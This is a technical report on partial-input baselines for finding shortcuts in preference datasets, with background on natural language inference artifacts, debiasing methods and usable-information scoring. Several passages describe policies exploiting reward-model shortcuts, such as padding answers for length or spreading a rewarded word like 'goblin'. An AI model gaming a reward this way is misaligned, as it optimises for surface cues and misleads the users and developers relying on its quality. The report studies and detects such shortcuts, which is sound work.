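# Partial-input baselines for finding shortcuts in preference datasets

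## What is a partial-input baseline, and why use one on preference data?

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that predicts labels from only part of each input. Researchers use it to test datasets for shortcuts. If the classifier still does well, something in the data gives the answer away, and a larger model trained on the same data may learn that shortcut instead of what the dataset was meant to teach. This report covers preference datasets, which developers use to teach language models what a good answer looks like.

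Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A is 240 words long and response B is 110. A rater reads both and prefers A. The prompt, the two responses and the rater's verdict make up one *preference pair*, in which A is the *chosen* response and B the *rejected* one. Now suppose a classifier sees only the two word counts. If it follows the *length heuristic*, which always picks the longer response, it gets this pair right. One correct guess means nothing, since random guessing is right half the time. But if the heuristic is right on 60 or 65 percent of thousands of pairs, then length alone carries information about which response was chosen. There may be a good reason for that (perhaps the longer answers really are more complete) or a bad one. The classifier can't distinguish between the two, but its accuracy shows that the role of length in the dataset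 is worth investigating.

### Where the labels come from

In the simplest case, a paid rater chooses the better response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with its models. At each turn, a worker saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one or, in separate conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Workers also marked how strong the preference was. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest mark and treated the rest as binary labels of equal weight. Such labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The company did not expect workers to check many facts, and workers often preferred responses containing broken web links, which still make an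 answer look researched.

Upvotes are a cheaper source of preference labels. SHP, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, uses them to label 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums. Raw scores would mislead, because early comments get more readers and so more votes. According to Stanford's dataset card for SHP (2023), a comment therefore counts as preferred only if it appeared later than its rival and still has the higher score. The card acknowledges that this rule doesn't fix a second problem, which is that Reddit shows scores publicly and a high score attracts further votes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) still takes its starting labels for pairs of human-written stories from Reddit votes, but distinguishes this implicit ordering from a human judgement made on request.

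Many teams use preference labels from AI models instead of people. Human preference data can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many newcomers turn to AI feedback for that reason. In UltraFeedback, a public example, GPT-4 scored several responses to each prompt, and each pair matches the highest-scoring response with a random lower-scoring one. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored such pairs again with a separate model and found that it often disagreed with GPT-4 about which response was better. An AI label therefore depends partly on the choice of judge, though the disagreement doesn't establish which model was wrong.

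The remaining source is construction, where the dataset's builder deliberately makes one response worse and nobody compares the two. In the RLCD dataset, which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied in *A Long Way to Go*, a model writes both responses, but the prompt for the rejected one adds an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs". In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng and colleagues (2025) label a larger model's response as chosen and a smaller model's as rejected, for instance with models of 72 billion and 7 billion parameters. Lambert describes a version for precise instructions, in which the builder asks a model for a poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with "g", asks again without that condition, and rejects the second poem.

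A constructed label records how a response was produced, so any feature that differs between the two methods' responses will predict the label, whether or not it relates to quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* that this is a systematic fault of pairs from two fixed models. If word counts predict which responses human raters choose, the raters may really prefer fuller answers, but the same score on constructed pairs may mean only that one method produces longer responses.

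### How a model learns from the pairs

The usual way to learn from preference pairs is to train a *reward model*, a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and a response into a single score. Nobody supplies the scores. The training process infers them from the verdicts, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

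$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The left-hand side is the probability that the chosen response wins. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing.

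The formula doesn't include the reason a response won, so a model can lower its loss by using any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses. The classifier from the opening example is a Bradley-Terry model whose score is $w$ times the number of words. If $w$ is 0.005, the 130-word difference in the wine-stain pair produces a score difference of 0.005 × 130 = 0.65, and the model gives response A a 66% chance of winning. A full reward model can also learn this length term, along with other features.

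Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the reward model to work. The language model in training, which the literature calls the *policy*, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scores well:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalizes distance between the policy $\pi$ and its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the policy could learn to produce strange text that happens to score highly.

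Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces each score in the Bradley-Terry formula with $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. Training then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model.

### Artifacts, shortcuts and the four steps

An *artifact* is a pattern in a dataset that comes from how people made the dataset rather than from the task it should represent. A *shortcut* is a prediction rule that relies on a cue correlated with the label instead of the quality the label should record. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that do well on test data of the same kind as the training data but fail on data of another kind. In one of its examples, a classifier detected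 pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and this let it score reasonably well because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) apply the definition to reward models in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. If chosen responses in the training data tend to be long, or to agree with the user, a reward model can rank responses by those attributes. Its accuracy then falls sharply on pairs where those attributes no longer predict which response was chosen.

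An artifact makes a shortcut possible, but a shortcut can also rest on a real regularity. Geirhos and colleagues point out that cows usually do stand on grass, but a classifier that detects grass will still miss a cow on a beach. Length may be similar, since Singhal and colleagues allow that a longer answer can be more informative and that length may be legitimate to reward. A successful baseline therefore reveals a *possible* shortcut, and calling it an artifact takes a further argument about how the data came about.

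Reading through the data will rarely turn up either. There is nothing odd about one pair in which the longer answer won, or about the next one. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, make the general point: people reason about examples one at a time, while artifacts show only in the aggregate, which is where machine learning finds its patterns. So the natural detector is another learning algorithm, with less to look at. They set out the method in four steps, given here with the word-count example:

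1. Choose which part of the input to keep (the two word counts).
2. Reduce every example to that part, in the training set and the test set alike.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training examples.
4. Test it on the reduced test examples. With two candidates in random order, guessing gives 50%.

Step 3 trains a new model because an existing reward model would return nonsense if given only two numbers, and its failure wouldn't show whether the numbers predict the label. A model trained on the numbers has the chance to learn any pattern linking them to the label. The result therefore describes the data. Finding out whether a particular reward model relies on length requires testing that model.

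The method comes from work on older language tasks such as natural language inference, which is deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers given only the second sentence scored well above chance on that task.

### What to leave in

A preference pair offers many ways to cut down the input, and each restriction answers its own question.

| The classifier sees | Question it answers |
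|---|---|
| The lengths of the two responses | Does the longer response tend to win? |
| Counts of headings, bullet points, bold text | Does layout predict the winner? |
| Which words or tokens occur, without their order | Do verbal habits predict the winner? |
| Which model or source wrote each response (*generator identity*) | Do some writers win whatever they write? |
| The opening words of both responses | Is the winner predictable before the answers get going? |
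| One full response, alone | Do chosen responses look different with nothing to compare them to? |
| Both full responses, without the prompt | Can a classifier pick the winner without the question? |

The restrictions in the last two rows are *response-only baselines*. Their results are harder to interpret than a length result because a reader can partly judge quality without the prompt, for example by noticing that an answer breaks off mid-sentence or contradicts itself. In general, when the classifier sees more of the input, its success is less surprising and is weaker evidence of a problem with the data.

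Running a classifier on the prompt alone is also useful. Both responses share the prompt, so it can't favour either. If the dataset's builders shuffled the order of the responses, as SHP's did, the score should be 50%, and anything clearly above that suggests a mistake in preparing the data.

Cues such as length and generator identity can overlap, since one model may write longer answers than another. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Style over Substance* by running separate classifiers on length, generator identity, and both together. Their data were human choices between two descriptions of the emotions in a video clip. The classifiers were given neither the descriptions nor the video.

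A baseline can also remove the suspect cue and keep the rest of the input. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of dataset tests built on this idea. They check whether a feature predicts the label by itself, whether anything outside the feature does, and whether the full input adds anything once the feature is known. In the paper's example of hate speech, swear words ought to help predict the label, but a dataset in which they completely determine it would be a poor test of anything else. The same tests can be applied to length, which the paper found to be a common artifact in preference data. Some association between length and winning may be tolerable, but a dataset is unacceptable if length accounts for most of what predicts the winner.

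### How a policy profits from a shortcut

The toy reward model described earlier adds 0.005 to the score for each word, so a policy that makes its answer a hundred words longer gains half a point, whatever the words are. The training algorithm can't distinguish this half point from one that came from a better answer, and padding is much easier to produce. The policy can also go beyond the range of lengths in the original pairs, adding words as long as the score rises faster than the penalty for drifting.

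In this way, a mild imbalance in the data can become a strong bias in the model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reviewing the published evidence, describes RLHF as dramatically amplifying a slight length skew in preference data. Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement they got from learned reward models. Other surface features carry the same risk. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested several such biases and found that the preference model's choices differed from those of the majority of human raters in 39.4% of evaluations. The risk remains with DPO, which trains the policy directly on the same pairs.

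A commercial system shows how odd a rewarded feature can be. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality setting. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs to the same problem without them. The setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", but the habit also spread to answers outside the setting. OpenAI does not say that this reward came from preference pairs, so the case illustrates how a policy responds to a rewarded cue, whatever the cue's origin.

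OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions only after GPT-5.5 had started training, and it had to add an instruction to its coding tool to limit them. A classifier that sees only which words occur might have caught the problem if someone had first run it on the responses that received high rewards, but counting the number of words in each response would not have.

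## How did classifiers that saw half the input expose inference datasets?

Partial-input baselines became widely known in 2018, when two research teams separately applied them to natural language inference. In this task, a system reads two sentences, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either.

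The hypothesis alone shouldn't determine the label. The hypothesis "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", follows from "Our two dogs are sitting on the couch", and is neutral if the premise is only that two dogs live in the house. If the three labels are equally common, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis should therefore get about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Some hypotheses are exceptions, such as "Paris is the capital of France", which is true whatever the premise. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) accept that such knowledge is part of understanding language, but argue that interesting inference should depend on both sentences.

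### What the hypotheses gave away

The best-known dataset for the task is SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). About 2,500 crowdworkers read photo captions and wrote a hypothesis for each label, producing 570,000 sentence pairs.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that classifies text using only the words and pairs of adjacent words in it. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with premises from ten genres of English, it scored 53.9% on genres it had trained on and 52.3% on new ones, compared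 with about 35% for the most common label. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results.

The team found the cues by measuring how much more often each word appeared with a label than it would if words and labels were unrelated. General words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" were associated with entailed hypotheses, added details ("tall", "sad") and reasons ("because") with neutral ones, and "nobody", "no" and "sleeping" with contradictions. Even the words most strongly associated with a label weren't very frequent, so the classifier's score came from many small cues. Length also helped predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer, perhaps because workers often made an entailed sentence by deleting words from the caption.

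These results don't show whether models with access to both sentences used the same cues, so Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into *easy* items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and *hard* items, which it got wrong. The hard items are a *conflicting slice*, the part of a test set on which a shortcut predicts the wrong answer. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on its hard ones. On MultiNLI's familiar genres, the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%.

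The gap is strong evidence that the models relied on the same cues, but it probably overstates how much. Ambiguous and mislabelled items are more likely to end up in the hard set, and these are difficult even for a model that ignores the cues. A score of 72.7% on items where the cues led the simpler classifier to the wrong label also means that the model relied heavily on the premise.

The models' scores are now out of date. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that RoBERTa, a stronger language model, reached 82.7% on the same hard SNLI items and 91.7% on the full test set. FastText's 67% is still relevant because it reflects cues in the dataset, and anyone who trains on SNLI today is training on those same cues.

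### Ten datasets and how people made them

Poliak and colleagues ran the test more widely, training InferSent, a neural network for inference, on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. The datasets fell into three groups. In *elicited* datasets, a person wrote each hypothesis to fit a label. In *judged* datasets, a procedure generated or paired the sentences and people then labelled them. *Recast* datasets were converted automatically from data for other language tasks.

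| Group | Dataset | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited | SNLI | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| Elicited | MultiNLI (validation set) | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| Judged | SciTail | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| Judged | JOCI | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| Judged | Add-one RTE | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Judged | SICK | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Judged | MPE | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Recast | SPR | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| Recast | FN+ | 61.1% | 57.5% |
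| Recast | DPR | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The baseline beat always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, with the largest relative margins on the two elicited ones. However, Poliak and colleagues saw no clear rule linking how a dataset was built to its bias, and SPR shows why. Its hypotheses include sentences like "Experts were sentient" (true) and "The campaign was sentient" (false). A classifier can get these right by learning what the nouns mean, which is real knowledge even though it bypasses the premise. In FN+, the problem was that its builders swapped single words automatically, which produced ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". These were mostly not entailed, so bad grammar predicted the label.

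So a high score can come from give-away words, grammar or legitimate knowledge, and you can't tell which from the score alone. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020), a survey of this research, makes the same point about partial baselines in general.

Low scores can also mislead, because the classifier may just be weak. In DPR, the hypothesis repeats the whole premise with a pronoun replaced by a noun, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". A person could judge that sentence without the premise, yet the classifier did no better than chance. Feng and colleagues later showed that datasets can contain cues that a partial-input baseline misses.

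### The instructions behind the artifacts

Bowman and colleagues asked each worker for three new captions and gave an example of each, all based on the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

- **Entailment** (definitely true): "There are animals outdoors."
- **Neutral** (might be true): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- **Contradiction** (definitely false): "The pets are sitting on a couch."

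The examples shown to workers already contain several of the artifacts. The entailment example replaces "dogs" with "animals", drops the number and adds "outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words most associated with entailment in SNLI. The neutral example adds a purpose, as many neutral hypotheses do. Gururangan and colleagues think the examples probably primed the workers, who also wanted to finish quickly. Photo captions mostly describe activities, so workers could contradict nearly any of them by writing that the person is asleep. MultiNLI's workers were given the same three requests, as *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) shows, and their hypotheses had similar but milder artifacts.

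This explanation is plausible, but neither 2018 team tested it by changing the instructions. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, came closer by keeping the instructions and changing the writers. They gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, then trained hypothesis-only classifiers on what the models wrote. A classifier built on the language model BERT reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on the human-written data. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Llama's hypotheses containing "catch", a word from the neutral example, were neutral 95% of the time.

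A classifier trained on the *human* hypotheses also scored 88% on GPT-4's, so the crowdworkers and GPT-4 had left some of the same cues. The instructions are a likely common cause, because the models do not seem to have reproduced SNLI from memory. Their sentences shared few words with the originals, and a manual review of thousands found different content rather than paraphrases. The result also matters for preference data because language models write most of the responses, and in this study they were more repetitive than the crowdworkers.

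### The same fault in neighbouring tasks

In visual question answering, a system answers a question about an image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was 87% accurate. The people who wrote the questions could see the image, so they tended to ask about things that were in it. A model given only the question scored 48.2% over the whole dataset, against 60.4% for the best model that also had the image. The researchers then collected, for as many questions as possible, a similar image with a different answer. This weakened the language cues but didn't eliminate them, since a question-only model trained and tested on the balanced data still scored 43.0%, against 24.0% for always giving the most common answer.

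Reading comprehension datasets varied more. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, scrambled either the questions or the passages and retrained existing models. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of artificial stories, models without the real question scored above 50%. On SQuAD, whose questions crowdworkers wrote about encyclopedia passages, models needed both inputs to do well. Scores fell from 79.1 to 14.8 without the question and to 4.0 without the passage.

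The task most like judging a preference pair is Story Cloze, in which a system reads a short story and picks the better of two endings. Poliak and colleagues recount that a 2017 classifier achieved the best result at the time using only the style of the endings, without the story.

Some dataset builders now run hypothesis-only tests themselves. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an inference dataset on Southeast Asian cultures, reports scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

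### How well repairs worked

Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the easy examples from the training set can create new artifacts. If a builder removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains only in entailed and neutral hypotheses, so it now predicts those labels. Deletion can also remove useful information, such as the fact that a dog is an animal.

Liu and colleagues tried a more selective version in *HypoNLI*. They searched the training hypotheses for short patterns, such as "There are no", that usually came with one label. Their easy test items contain only patterns that point to the right label, and their hard items contain only patterns that point to the wrong one. These sets therefore differ from the 2018 ones. They then removed training pairs containing any pattern that predicted a label more than 80% of the time, leaving about two thirds of SNLI.

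They also tried *adversarial debiasing*. A second classifier tries to predict the label from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis, while training pushes the model to make that impossible and still solve the task. The strongest version used the patterns to give some training examples more weight and adjusted the weights as training went on. These are the results for InferSent on SNLI:

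| Training method | Full test set | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 97.2% | 58.9% |
| Random removal of a third of the data | 83.5% | 96.9% | 56.6% |
| Removal of pairs with strong patterns | 82.9% | 90.4% | 60.0% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6% | 92.5% | 59.9% |
| Adversarial, with pattern-based weights | 80.9% | 78.2% | 67.3% |

Removing the patterned pairs gained only 1.1 points on hard items over standard training. It did better than random removal, so the choice of pairs mattered, but losing training data cancelled much of the benefit. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 70% raised accuracy on hard items slightly further, to 61.5%, but stricter filtering did harm. At a threshold of 50%, only 4% of the data remained, and accuracy on hard items fell to 56.0%. The strongest adversarial version cut the gap between easy and hard items from 38.3 points to 10.9, but most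 of the reduction came from a 19.0-point drop on easy items, while hard items improved by 8.4 points. A smaller gap is therefore a poor measure of success unless the separate scores are reported too.

*Product-of-experts* training keeps all the data. In the version by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, a hypothesis-only classifier is ready before the main model starts training, and the two then make joint predictions:

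$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

Here $p$ contains the main model's probabilities for the three labels, $b$ contains the hypothesis-only classifier's, and $\hat{p}$ is the joint prediction used to compute the training loss. Suppose the hypothesis contains "nobody" and $b$ gives contradiction 90% and the other labels 5% each. If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the joint prediction is also 90% contradiction. When contradiction is the right label, the loss is 0.11, compared with 1.10 for the main model on its own, so training does little to teach the main model what "nobody" predicts. When the right label is entailment, the loss is 3.0, and to reduce it the main model must find evidence in the premise strong enough to outweigh the classifier's prediction. After training, the developer discards the hypothesis-only classifier and uses the main model alone.

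Simple reweighting, by contrast, only gives less weight to examples that the hypothesis-only classifier confidently gets right. Clark and colleagues built a case where this fails. An added token ruled out one of the three labels, so the classifier gave the right answer a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, and all the weights came out almost equal.

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, tested a product of experts on the hard SNLI items from 2018. It raised InferSent's accuracy on those items from 68.9% to 73.7% but lowered it by almost four points on the full test set. BERT, a stronger model, rose from 80.5% to 82.2% on the hard items and lost only 0.4 points on the full set. An earlier adversarial method had lowered InferSent's accuracy on the hard items to 66.3%. They attribute this drop to erasing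 the features that help a hypothesis-only classifier succeed, which can include information the task needs.

A more recent experiment is harder to interpret. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports that SNLI accuracy barely changed, from 89.30% to 89.10%, while the model's agreement with a hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. Despite the title, the method is a form of reweighting. Whether the drop in agreement is an improvement depends on the classifier's accuracy, because a perfect model would agree with the classifier exactly as often as the classifier is right. Mathew gives that accuracy as 45.8% in one place and 57.7% in others. If 45.8% is correct, the new model agrees about as often as it should, but if 57.7% is correct, even the standard model agreed too rarely. Mathew doesn't report a score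 on the hard items, which would have helped.

### What changes with preferences

An inference label is meant to describe a relation between two texts, so if a classifier can predict it from only one of them, there is reason to suspect a flaw in the dataset. Preference labels are different because some faults in a response are visible without the prompt, so a response-only baseline should beat 50% even on excellent data. SPR is a better comparison for preference data than SNLI, because the classifier's high score on SPR came partly from knowledge that a good model should have.

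Artifacts also depend on whether the text was written to fit a label. SNLI's workers knew the label before writing, and constructed preference pairs are made in much the same way. An instruction to "generate unhelpful outputs" is similar to a request for a definitely false caption, and is likely to leave the same sort of traces. Human raters, AI judges and Reddit voters instead assess text that already exists. The same is true of the judged inference datasets, where the baseline gained between five and seven points on two datasets and nothing on three. Judged preference datasets may therefore have milder artifacts, although the comparison is limited because inference annotators had a definition to apply, while someone choosing the better of two answers has more room for personal taste. A consistent taste for long answers would link length to the label even if no writer had intended it.

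## How do you build and score such a baseline for preference pairs?

A logistic regression is enough for a basic baseline on preference pairs. The auditor turns each response into a few numbers, such as its word and bullet point counts, subtracts one response's numbers from the other's, and fits the regression to the differences. Scoring the baseline properly is harder, because mistakes in splitting, truncating or ordering the data can change the accuracy by tens of percentage points.

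### The difference classifier

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, write out the recipe. They scored each response on 13 features plus its length, rescaled every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training data, and took the difference between the two responses. A logistic regression then learned one weight per feature:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\big[f_j(A) - f_j(B)\big]\Big)$$

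Here $f_j(A)$ is the rescaled value of feature $j$ for response A, and $w_j$ is its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a simple score. Go and colleagues wanted a good preference model, so their features included helpfulness and factuality, which a language model rated with access to the prompt. An auditor uses the same formula with features that shouldn't determine the preferred response on their own.

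In the wine-stain pair, the responses differ by 130 words. If word counts in the dataset have a standard deviation of 100, the rescaled difference is 1.3. Multiplying it by a weight of 0.5 gives 0.65, which corresponds to a 66% chance that the longer response wins, the same chance the toy reward model gave it. Rescaling lets the auditor compare the weights of features measured in different units.

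The weights are harder to interpret when features are correlated, as length and bullet points usually are. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) uses rescaled differences in length, citations and unique content, and checks how much correlation among them inflates the uncertainty of each weight. The variance inflation factors are all below 2, so correlation increases each standard error by less than about 41%.

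The formula has no intercept, the constant that most logistic regression software adds by default. Without one, swapping the responses reverses the sign of every difference, so a response keeps its 66% in either position. If an intercept adds 0.5 in favour of the first response and A's features give it a lead of 0.2, A gets $\sigma(0.7)$, or 67%, when A is first, and B gets $\sigma(0.3)$, or 57%, when B is first. Either way, the classifier picks the first response. If the file always lists the chosen response first, the intercept alone can produce 100% accuracy.

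### Where the prompt goes

A prompt-only baseline should score 50% because any feature of the prompt has a difference of zero in the formula, and $\sigma(0)$ is 50%. If a fair coin decides the order of each pair, the label "A won" is independent of the prompt, so even a more powerful classifier can't do better. On 1,000 test pairs, a prompt-only baseline should score between about 47% and 53% in 95 audits out of 100.

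A premise-only baseline for natural language inference has no such guarantee, because no coin toss makes the label independent of the premise. If workers had written more contradictions for some premises than for others, the premise would help predict the label. In SNLI, workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption used as a premise, so the premise should reveal little about the label. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, found that BERT could extract almost no information about the labels from the premises.

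The prompt can still affect how much a feature of the responses matters. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people rate AI responses, the weight on response length rose with prompt length and was higher in conversations about controversial topics. To capture the effect of prompt length, an auditor can add a feature equal to the difference in response length multiplied by prompt length. This feature changes sign when the responses swap places, so the classifier still needs no intercept.

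### Measuring the result in bits

Accuracy counts correct picks but ignores how confident the classifier was in each. *Usable information*, or V-information, takes confidence into account. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines it as the improvement in prediction that a given family of models $\mathcal{V}$ can get from an input. Ethayarajh and colleagues show why the limit to one family matters with the example of encrypted text, which contains as much information as the original in the classical sense, although almost no model can use it.

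The definition compares the best predictions with and without the input:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big]$$

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

$Y$ is the label, $X$ the input and $\varnothing$ an empty input. $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that model $f$ gives to the correct label, and $-\log_2$ of that probability measures surprise in bits. Surprise is 0 bits when the correct label gets 100% probability, 1 bit at 50%, and 2 bits at 25%. The symbol $\inf$ stands for the lowest average surprise any model in the family can reach.

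Estimating this normally takes two models, one trained on the real inputs and one on blanks, both scored on held-out data. If the two responses in each preference pair are in random order, the second model is unnecessary because the best prediction without any input is 50%. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is then 1 bit, and the usable information is 1 minus the classifier's average surprise in bits.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also define a version for single examples, *pointwise* V-information or PVI:

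$$\mathrm{PVI}(x\to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

Here $g$ is the model trained on blanks and $g'$ is the one trained on inputs. The dataset's usable information is the average PVI. A negative PVI means the input made the correct label look less likely, and some of the examples with the lowest values in a grammar dataset were mislabelled. In a length-only audit, the pairs with the lowest values are those in which a much shorter response won, and they are good ones to read first.

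True usable information is never negative, because its definition requires the model family to include models that ignore the input, but an estimate from a badly trained model can be. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four models on SNLI for ten passes through the data, the estimates were lowest after the tenth pass, although test accuracy had fallen only slightly. The models began assigning lower probability to the correct labels well before they started choosing wrong ones, so an auditor who tracks only accuracy can miss this overfitting.

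### Ten tests for a suspect feature

Zhang and colleagues build their data checklist from five of these measurements. Each has two tests, because a builder may want a high value or a low one. The threshold is normally 0.01 bits, to allow for estimation error.

| Information about the label in... | Passes if above the threshold | Passes if below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| the full input | Viability: the labels are learnable | Unviability: they aren't |
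| the feature alone | Applicability: the feature helps | Inapplicability: it doesn't |
| everything except the feature | Non-exclusivity: the rest helps too | Exclusivity: only the feature helps |
| the full input, once the feature is known | Insufficiency: the feature isn't enough | Sufficiency: it is |
| the full input, once everything except the feature is known | Necessity: the feature adds something unique | Redundancy: it doesn't |

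The last two rows use *conditional* usable information, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Conditional probing*. You can measure what the full text adds to length by training one classifier on length alone and another on length and the text together, then subtracting the first result from the second. Scoring two features separately can mislead. For example, a feature that correctly predicts exactly the cases length gets wrong may have a lower score than length but still improve predictions when combined with it.

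In Zhang and colleagues' hate-speech example, the full tweets contained 0.649 bits of information about the label, and a list of offensive words contained 0.563 bits. The list easily passes the applicability test. It passes the insufficiency test at a threshold of 0.01 but fails at 0.1, so the result depends on how much the builder will let one feature dominate.

A feature can be sufficient without being exclusive. Offensive words, for example, could be sufficient because nothing else in the tweet improves the prediction, but not exclusive because the surrounding words also predict the label. Zhang and colleagues' claims that exclusivity implies sufficiency and that necessity is stronger than applicability can fail when features predict the label only in combination. Suppose raters prefer the longer response when a prompt asks for detail and the shorter one when it asks for brevity, with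 equal numbers of both. Length alone then gives 0 bits of information about the label, and so does the prompt, but together they determine every label. Length therefore passes necessity and exclusivity but fails applicability and sufficiency.

Removing a feature can be difficult too. To remove the length difference from a pair, Zhang and colleagues repeat the shorter response until it is as long as the other. A classifier might still use the repetition to tell which response was shorter. Their finding that length is useful but insufficient in two preference datasets doesn't depend on this method, since the applicability and sufficiency tests don't remove anything.

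### A worked example

Take 1,000 test pairs, none with equal lengths, in which the longer response won 590 times. The length heuristic is 59% accurate. If the pairs are independent, its 95% interval is

$$0.59 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.59\times 0.41}{1000}} = 0.59 \pm 0.03,$$

or about 56% to 62%. A logistic regression with length as its only feature and a positive weight makes the same picks, so it has the same accuracy. It also attaches a probability to each pick, which the calculation in bits requires.

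Suppose first that the classifier gives the longer response 59% every time. When the longer response wins, the PVI is $1 + \log_2 0.59$, or 0.24 bits. When it loses, the PVI is $1 + \log_2 0.41$, or −0.29 bits. The average is

$$0.59\times 0.239 - 0.41\times 0.286 \approx 0.024 \text{ bits.}$$

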